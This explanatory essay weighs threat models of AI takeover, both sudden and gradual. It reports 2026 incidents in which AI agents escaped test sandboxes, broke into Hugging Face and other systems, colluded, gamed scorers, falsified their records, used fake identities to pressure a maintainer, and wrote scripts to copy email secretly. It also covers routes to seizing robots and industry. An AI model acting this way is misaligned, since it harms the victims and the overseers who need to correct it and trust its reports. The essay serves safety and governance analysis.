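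The robots would also have to multiply fast enough to be able to make new panels before the old ones reach the end of their 30 years. If two robots could double their number every year, there would be a million in about 19 years. If each doubling took two years, there would be only about 65,000 after 30 years. A machine population grows only while it builds machines faster than they wear out. If 10% of the machines fail each year and the robots can replace only 5%, the population shrinks however long the AI waits.

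Byrnes answers one part of this well. The human chip industry is extremely complicated because companies compete on cost, and an AI alone in the world wouldn't need to. It could use slower machines that are much easier to build, and run millions of them to make up for their slowness. Nobody has tried to run a chip industry this way, so we don't know how small or simple it could be.

Byrnes's story depends heavily on the assumption that everyone is dead. If an attack killed 99.9% of people, his two robots would face 8 million survivors. The survivors would want the same solar panels as the robots, and some would probably know what had attacked them. RAND says the AI would need capable machines to finish killing people, but Byrnes's AI needs people to be dead while it builds those machines. An AI could avoid this problem by building a large robot workforce before it attacked, or by keeping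 some people alive to work for it.

### How fast could robots replace human industry?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson and published by the research group Forethought, examines how such a workforce might grow. The title refers to a process in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots and more factories. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers. They estimate that with today's physical technology and enough AI to do all the thinking, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. Later, very small machines might double in days or weeks.

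A million robots would become just over a billion after ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. An AI with a robot in every factory and power station might then no longer need people. Over ten years, its dependence on people would fall gradually, but if the growth took only ten months, it might stop needing them before governments had agreed on a response.

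But growth can continue like this only if robots can make everything that goes into a robot. One part, perhaps a chip, might still come from plants that people run, and those plants might supply enough for only 10 million robots a year. Starting from a million and doubling each year, the robots would reach 16 million after four years. The next doubling would require 16 million chips, more than the plants could supply. The population could then grow by only 10 million a year, and would take about another 98 years to reach a billion. Depending on people for a single part can therefore stretch a ten-year process to about a century, and people would know which supply to cut off.

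An AI would need to replace only part of the economy, though. Much of what people produce is food, housing, clothing and entertainment for other people. An AI that cared only about its own survival could abandon those industries and use its robots for power, mining, transport and chip production. That might take far fewer than a billion robots, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the minimum.

The AI would also need permission to build mines and factories, since they are hard to hide. Another participant in the exchange with Byrnes thought permission would be easy to get, because companies want profits and governments want power. An AI that offered both, along with cheap goods and better medicine, might get more offers of land than it could use. Byrnes compares such an AI to Stalin, who became dictator without superhuman abilities. The critic answered that Stalin won by waiting, making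 alliances and breaking them, and that he took over a state that other people kept running. Their views are close here, since the critic also expects a successful AI takeover to look something like Stalin's rise.

An AI might be able to skip the construction phase if people had already built the robots for their own use. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI adversary. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. If they didn't, an AI could seize a workforce overnight. The robots would still need spare parts and electricity, so the AI would also have to control the factories and power stations that supply them, or have enough robots to run them.

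## Would there be warnings or failed attempts first?

An AI that had to build or seize a robot workforce could make mistakes along the way, and weaker systems would probably have made similar mistakes before it. A smaller, survivable failure that shows people a larger danger is called a warning shot. If people act on warning shots, humanity has a chance to change course before any decisive move. Much more evidence about warning shots has been available since the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into several real organisations.

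### The first critical try

Yudkowsky allows that things may go wrong before the first critical try, but he worries about that try because a failure then would leave nobody to learn from it. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, he says that if we could go back four years and try again after each failure, we would find out what works within a hundred years.

This alone doesn't mean the first try must fail, since engineers sometimes get a new machine right by testing its parts. Yudkowsky also argues that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. A more intelligent system has more options, so a problem may first appear when the system is already dangerous, or come back after a patch seemed to have fixed it.

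One of his examples is an AI that behaves better in order to deceive its developers. If we knew nothing else, he says, we might guess that this problem turns up about midway through the series. Around half of the problems would then appear only after AI systems had begun to fake good behaviour. Suppose there are 20 problems, so that ten come late, and developers have a 90% chance of having foreseen and solved each one. If these chances are independent, the chance that they have dealt with all ten is

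$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

With a 99% chance for each problem, the result rises to 90%. The numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on how well people can anticipate problems they haven't seen. Yudkowsky allows that researchers could provoke some late problems early, in a laboratory. They would have to guess which ones, and their solutions would have to keep working in a much stronger system.

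In his June 2022 reply, Christiano agrees that we have to succeed on the first critical try. But he expects researchers to learn a lot about what works beforehand, through experiments and failures with weaker systems. He worries more that nothing forces anyone to solve the problem before building AGI. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but doesn't change the science nearly as much.

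Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waits. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive work, and this selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can develop nanotechnology.

This is a good argument that people will know roughly how capable AI is, but an AI can show all its abilities and still hide its goals. A treacherous turn requires only a hidden intention, so even the best product on the market could carry one out. Training also selects only for abilities that somebody grades. Developers don't normally reward a model for showing how well it can deceive them, so that skill could grow unnoticed unless they test for it directly.

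### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. They got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company had not planned to release, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

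According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

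The agents' apparent motive was very narrow. Many of them had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to cheat, but thought an automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about this concerned only the scorer, never people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The break-in therefore doesn't look like a treacherous turn, since an AI with a patient plan to defeat humanity would be unlikely to have exposed itself for a test score.

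The agents' loyalty to one another is more worrying, especially for anyone who hopes AI systems will keep each other in check. Some agents spoiled their own chances of passing to get information for the group. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI found others that refused, and a few that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

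OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by Claude models, and in August the company found a fourth that its search had missed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

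The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July, during 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Models and date | Harm | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Read a user's personal information on another organisation's system | Anthropic found it in August |
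| Claude Opus 4.7, April or later | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of a company's data and deleted records | Anthropic's search in July |
| Claude Mythos 5, April or later | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | Anthropic's search in July |
| Anthropic research model, April or later | Broke into a company's application, then stopped on realising that it was real | Anthropic's search in July |
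| OpenAI agents, July | Broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July; OpenAI linked them to the attack on 20 July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July | None found | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July |

AISI's incident did the least damage, but it comes closest to the deception that Yudkowsky worries about. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had never told it to deceive anyone, but it invented several identities and used them to pressure the person who had to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

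The person in charge refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded, and the outcome depended on human vigilance. It can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

### Why tests gave little warning

Anthropic admits in a later assessment of the four break-ins that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. In July it had said that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

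Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, making it clearer each time that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, an AI that reads other models' written reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that its whole environment was simulated.

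Researchers already knew that models can recognise tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, found that believing they are in a test makes models behave better. The researchers had trained models not to break rules in secret, and the rate at which OpenAI's o3 did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

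In hacking exercises, believing that the environment is simulated can make a model behave worse, because attacking a simulated company harms nobody. When Anthropic recreated parts of the break-ins as simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a close copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. We can't tell from this what they would do to a real target.

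Agents may recognise that a test site is a copy. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account of a BleepingComputer report, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs in October 2026. About 40 agents, repeatedly told never to give up, probed Epoch AI's live website for official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist. Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch couldn't confirm this.

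The best support for Christiano comes from an experiment that deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Anthropic suspected that faulty training tasks, which reward cheating or are impossible without it, had contributed to the break-ins. It trained a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the company's released models behaved as badly in the same simulated hacking tests. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded some similar cheating during training.

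So a failure in fairly weak systems pointed researchers to a possible cause, which they could test without endangering anyone. Christiano expected this kind of learning. But these agents wrote down much of what they were doing, and people could read it afterwards. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that have learned to leave no such evidence, and the experiment doesn't show how to correct those.

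### What the warnings changed

People missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI dates the first message between its agents to 12 May, and one of its teams saw an agent using a message board later that month. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, a security team accidentally cleared the board while repairing a system the agents had overloaded. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 69 days after the first message.

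The company had invested in monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't used that monitoring on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

After the break-ins became public, the companies went further and paused some of their own work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on models it planned to release. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused some advanced training, making it the second leading developer to do so. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models until its partners had agreed to stricter rules. In August, OpenAI said a significant number of projects would stay paused until they met its new security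 standard.

Anthropic had reacted to smaller signs before the summer. It says it threw away three days of training in February because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

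The responses became more public in September, when Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a far more destructive warning shot than any so far, though people could presumably still recover.

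Parekh (2026) recounts in a newsletter that by late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of test results.

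Governments have done less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway have called for compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail. Christiano's worry about institutions still seems justified, since a company can end its own pause whenever it wants. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after it published its account of the break-in.

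On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a new incident in which one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

False alarms make warnings less useful because people who hear many of them may ignore a real one. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US Secretary of Homeland Security repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations have instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

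### How much should the incidents change our minds?

Supporters of the incremental picture can point out that small failures came first, and people investigated them and changed what they were doing. There have also been many such failures. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak in March.

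Supporters of the decisive picture can answer that people catch only the systems too weak or too careless to hide. An AI waiting until it could win wouldn't appear in these counts. Even agents that made little effort to hide from people often went unnoticed. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case.

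Both pictures therefore lead us to expect incidents like these, though perhaps not equally. Let $I$ be the incremental picture, $D$ the decisive one, and $E$ the evidence of 2026. Suppose that $E$ had a probability of 0.9 if $I$ is right and 0.6 if $D$ is right. For someone who began with even odds,

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1.5$$

The odds move only from 50:50 to 60:40. They are the odds of one picture against the other, so they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

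The result depends mostly on the 0.6. Someone who thinks the decisive picture requires a very fast takeoff, with no clumsy middle stage, might have given these incidents a probability of only 0.2, and should now favour the incremental picture by 82 to 18. But someone who expects weaker systems to misbehave openly on either picture should use 0.9 for both and stay at 50:50.

The five incidents are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, so repeating the update for each one would be a mistake. The break-ins all happened in hacking tests, usually with a task that the agents couldn't complete as intended, and the same partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Five independent incidents, each with the same two probabilities, would have raised the probability of the incremental picture from 50% to 88%.

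A fall in the number of detected incidents would also be hard to interpret. Suppose this year's models misbehave 100 times and people detect 90 cases. If next year's models misbehave 200 times but people detect only 40 cases, the count falls by more than half while the real number doubles. To tell this apart from progress, developers need to estimate roughly how many cases they miss. They could do this by planting known cases of misbehaviour and checking how many their monitors find.

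A failed attempt to seize power would be much stronger evidence for the incremental picture. If such an attempt had a probability of 0.5 under the incremental picture and 0.1 under the decisive one, seeing it would raise the probability of the incremental picture from 50% to about 83%. Investigators have so far found no such attempt. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

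## How could small harms add up to the same end?

Humanity could also lose control of its future without any AI system planning an attack. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) tells two stories of how this could happen once people have put AI systems to work across society. Christiano wrote them because he thought things probably wouldn't go wrong through a surprise attack by one malicious system.

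### Getting what we can measure

In Christiano's first story, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so institutions increasingly pursue measurable substitutes, such as profit instead of value to customers. A campaign, for example, can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

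A substitute can work well until the system pursuing it becomes more capable. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of crimes that people report. An hour spent preventing crime cuts that number by two, and an hour spent discouraging complaints cuts it by one, so the police prevent crime. Then AI makes both activities more effective, so that an hour of prevention cuts reports by four and an hour of discouragement cuts them by ten. If the police still try to lower the number as fast as they can, they stop preventing crime, and real crime rises while reported crime falls faster than before.

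Christiano expects people to notice such failures at first and to fix them with better measures and rules against manipulation. But as the economy grows more complicated, they need AI to design the fixes, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but when they try to use their money, their advisers manipulate them into thinking the money has had an effect. People may end up alive and rich on paper but with no influence over where society is going.

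Companies already lobby against the public interest, which makes the story plausible, but Christiano still has to show that AI would make this old problem permanent. He argues that human reasoning would eventually be too weak to compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error.

### Competition without a culprit

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his "Production Web" story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can. Within a few years most of them have replaced their human workers, with generous retirement packages. The companies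 also switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

Goods stay cheap, so it's hard to show a court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time everybody agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut the factories down, and the machines gradually use up what people need to live.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries offer looser rules and boom, so stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up.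 Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than changing his alone. Critch infers that correcting or shutting down one AI system may achieve little while competition keeps producing replacements.

Critch chose the same ending for all three versions, so they don't show that the ending is robust. His argument depends on how strong the competition would be and whether it would always push safety standards down. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes pushed standards up.

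### Why institutions serve people at all

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a more general mechanism. People control the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Position* also describes implicit control, which people have because these systems can't function without human participation. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of control.

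Companies pay people because they need workers, and people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If machines do the work, people lose the wages and much of that influence. A government that relies on workers' taxes and soldiers' obedience has to keep both groups reasonably content. One that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with robots could ignore a strike or a mutiny. In culture, people tend to drop ideas that make their lives worse. If AI produces most of what they read and provides much of their companionship, harmful ideas could spread because they hold attention.

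Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Companies can use their profits to buy political influence and shape the news, and changes in public opinion alter what voters demand. So anyone who expects the government to protect people from economic harm has to explain why it would still want to after these changes.

Retired people are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work but governments in rich democracies court them for their votes. An explicit control such as voting can evidently protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But retired people live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and people displaced by machines would have no such allies.

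### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her accumulative hypothesis with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Two rival blocs run separate technological and financial systems. Propaganda has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hacked household devices can attack power grids.

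Kasirzadeh analyses the collapse in four stages. It begins with a perturbation, a disturbance that may be small. The disturbance spreads through the connections between systems. It then cascades, as each failure causes others and some effects feed back to their source. Finally, the rising pressure pushes society past a threshold, and it changes abruptly. In MISTER, a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and people who no longer trust their institutions can't organise a response. AI failures spread through hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

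A simple model shows how small changes could lead to such a threshold. Suppose each failure causes $R$ further failures on average. If $R$ is below 1, a single initial failure leads to this many in total:

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

The average total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Once $R$ reaches 1, the average total has no limit in the model. A society could therefore connect its systems more and more closely for years with little visible effect, until one more connection made a runaway collapse possible.

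MISTER doesn't illustrate this very well, though. Kasirzadeh's theory requires only a modest final disturbance, but the attack in MISTER blacks out three continents, which would badly hurt a healthy society too. She also has to show that the collapse would be permanent. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, she replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how fast a crisis can spread. But world output fell in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year, so the pandemic supports her claim about spread but not the claim that humanity couldn't recover.

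### A slow build-up with a sudden end

Christiano's second story in *What failure looks like* also ends abruptly. Developers keep the AI systems that score well in training. A system that wants influence for its own ends would also try to score well, because that is how it would gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. Favouring systems that seem nice wouldn't solve the problem, because seeming nice would then be the best way for such a system to gain influence.

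At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Over time, society comes to depend on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they all failed together. Then a crisis such as a war makes a few systems misbehave, which worsens the crisis and causes more to fail. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. In a quieter version, military leaders find that their machines ignore an order, and they have to rely on the same machines to respond.

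Christiano adds that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something more like one system winning by surprise. He doubts that one system would win by being far ahead of the others, but in his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin* he gave a good chance to an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist.

Seven well-known takeover stories differ mainly in what they assume about people and how much they require of the AI. Besides those already described, Critch tells a faster version of the Production Web, in which several systems become superintelligent within months. In a later story, Christiano describes AI systems that people train to make the world look good. A factory colludes with its auditors, people respond with more sensors and penalties, and eventually seizing the sensors by force becomes the systems' easiest option.

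| Story | Pressure on people to keep using AI | What the AI must be able to do | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system leaps far ahead | Matters little after release | Win from almost nothing | Sudden |
| Several systems leap ahead together | Strong | Build and defend its own industry | Gradual |
| Christiano's first story | Quite strong | Nothing hostile, since people hand over power | No clear moment |
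| Factories and auditors | Fairly strong | Seize sensors and overpower people from inside the economy | Sudden |
| Production Web | Very strong | Defend industry that people let it build | Gradual |
| Christiano's second story | Strong, despite serious accidents | Win during a crisis | Sudden |
| One project pulls ahead in a slow takeoff | A race for dominance | Defeat people and rival AIs | Sudden |

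Four of the seven stories end suddenly, and three of those four begin with AI spreading through the economy over years. The fast stories require an AI that can win from a weak starting position, but little from people beyond the decision to build it. In the slow stories, the AI needs less ability because it already has money, factories and permission to use them. But people have to keep deploying it for years, often after seeing it go wrong.

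In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's first story, 16% to his second, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes. The survey is old and records only opinions, but even in 2021 these specialists didn't treat the single superintelligence as the standard case.

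### Would people notice and correct course?

Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels suggest different answers. The danger of nuclear war was obvious from the first bombs, and leaders who started one would suffer from it almost immediately. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fossil fuels brought profits first and damage decades later, much of it to other people, and the world kept burning more fuel. The break-ins of 2026 were dramatic and had identifiable victims, and they led developers to pause some work, but a slow loss of influence would probably look more like climate change.

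Fixes that work could also make the danger worse. There would be no catastrophe if people could correct every fault in an AI system as it appeared, and a long series of accidents they couldn't correct would probably frighten them into stopping. The most dangerous case is one where early repairs work and people respond by handing more over to AI systems, until the systems become too capable to repair. Christiano warns that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

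The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules, even as the whole system became more fragile. She concludes that accidents are less likely to prompt action against some accumulating risks than against decisive ones. She proposes adapting the stress tests that central banks now use to estimate how a sudden shock would affect banks.

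In the cascade model, the average cascade grows from two failures to five when $R$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The public might not notice this accumulating risk, but a regulator that recorded every failure and its causes could.

Vredenburgh also explains why caution might fail even if people understood the danger. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. But suppose governments make 500 separate decisions to deploy AI, and each adds a 0.02% chance of catastrophe. No single decision looks reckless, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. The principle doesn't settle whether to judge each decision or the whole set. Politicians can also point to the benefits each new system offers.

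AI systems could help monitor one another, but only if they make different mistakes. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of failures would all miss the same failure only one time in a thousand, whereas three copies of one model might all miss the same 10%. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that such a shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement to a human overseer.

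### Would loyal AIs stop the drift?

In the discussion below Critch's story, Christiano objected that the companies' AI systems must already be misaligned. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders wouldn't let them run out of food or air. It would explain the danger to its board and try to reach an agreement with the other companies, whose AIs would have the same reason to agree.

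Critch answered that competition would erode this loyalty. Consulting the board takes time, so the board tells its AI to stop asking. The AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less, but the board insists because competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none can arrange it. Critch therefore wants more research on how companies and countries with AI could bargain with one another.

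He also treats alignment as a matter of degree, and points out that a number very close to 1 can shrink to almost nothing when multiplied by itself often enough:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

If each decision had a 0.9999 chance of being acceptable, a million decisions would almost certainly include a bad one. But that matters only if bad decisions are fatal or nobody corrects them. A bias that all the systems share, such as a slight preference for growth, would be much more dangerous than random mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

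Much of the dispute concerns the cost of looking after people. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal and earn 20% a year on what they own. One group reinvests everything, and the other spends 5% of its earnings on human needs. After 50 years, the group that supports people is 66% as large as its rival. If it spent half of its earnings, it would be only about 1% as large. Christiano thinks the cost would be very small, which seems right for a rich economy, because spending on human needs wouldn't have to grow as fast as output. Critch accepts this for the long run but expects ruthless companies to gain a decisive advantage early, while the cost is still high.

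AIs loyal to their owners would probably prevent much of the harm in the Production Web, but they wouldn't necessarily serve people who own nothing. If most people lost their wages, they might have to depend on the generosity of the AIs' owners.

### Could people take control back?

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the decision. Counting the AIs, almost no one doing anything in the world would want to reverse it. In one version of Critch's story, governments find they can't shut down the production web without a civil war.

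Both cases describe a very late stage. A city that automated its hospitals last year could rehire the doctors, but after 30 years there might be few left to rehire. How easily people could reverse the change depends largely on whether they keep their skills, spare equipment and legal authority.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption that Kasirzadeh shares with *Gradual Disempowerment*, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is a serious problem for MISTER, because a divided world with crashed markets and failing power grids would struggle to make advanced chips. The damage might therefore slow the technology that caused it. The criticism is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, since an economy could boom while people lost influence over it, but that account still depends on AI that can replace most human work.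 Vredenburgh's commentary suggests a partial defence of Kasirzadeh, that the accumulative risk could remain even if AI stopped improving, because it comes from how widely people deploy the systems they already have.

Incremental accounts can also be too flexible. Prosperity fits Christiano's first story and an economic depression fits MISTER, so almost any economic news could seem to confirm one of them. Critics say the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and proposes testing the model through monitoring and simulations. Her answer is reasonable, but the tests can't count against her hypothesis until it has measurable thresholds.

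The incremental case would be weaker if governments repeatedly took functions back from AI when it performed badly, even when that slowed growth. It would also be weaker if people who had lost their jobs to machines kept their political influence for decades, or if failures in heavily automated industries stayed small as those industries became more connected. If the opposite happened in each case, the incremental accounts would look much stronger.

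### What each picture asks for in practice

If one mistake could be fatal, people need good evidence that a system is safe before they first run it. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised controls similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons. They would include international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response.

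For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risk across banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that governments would have to make sure displaced people can still meet their needs. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, money alone wouldn't be enough, because people who live on payments from a system that doesn't need them have little leverage over it. Societies would also have to keep some decisions and skills in human hands, for example by requiring that people can still run the courts and the power grid.

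These precautions can conflict. A single licensed developer would be easier to inspect before each new system, but everyone would depend on the same model and on the company or government that controlled it. Having many competing developers would avoid that dependence, but they would be under more pressure to cut corners, and there would be more chances for one of them to make the fatal mistake.

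Some measures protect against both a sudden strike and gradual harm. Strong cybersecurity makes it harder for an AI system to steal resources before an attack and makes a chain of accidental failures less likely. If armies and power companies can operate without AI, an AI system gains less from a sudden strike, and people can more easily reverse a slow transfer of control. Outside inspectors can look for hidden goals and record how much authority a company has given its systems. An enforceable agreement among developers to slow down would leave more time for safety tests and weaken the competition that drives Critch's story.

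Yudkowsky doubts that such measures would be enough, because a careless developer could still build the system that kills everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, he says humanity needs a "pivotal act", a large task that an aligned AI carries out to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offers as a rough indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as his plan.

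In his reply, Christiano called the idea misguided. Aligned AI systems could speed up safety research, convincingly demonstrate the dangers of unaligned ones, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise use to grow explosively. Many such contributions could greatly reduce the risk even if no single one was decisive. He thinks the search for a single act gives people unrealistic ideas about what AI companies should do.

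A pivotal act like the one Yudkowsky describes would itself be a decisive move, so people who doubt that a hostile AI could win this way should also doubt that a friendly one could. A government that learned of the plan might also attack the project before it was ready.
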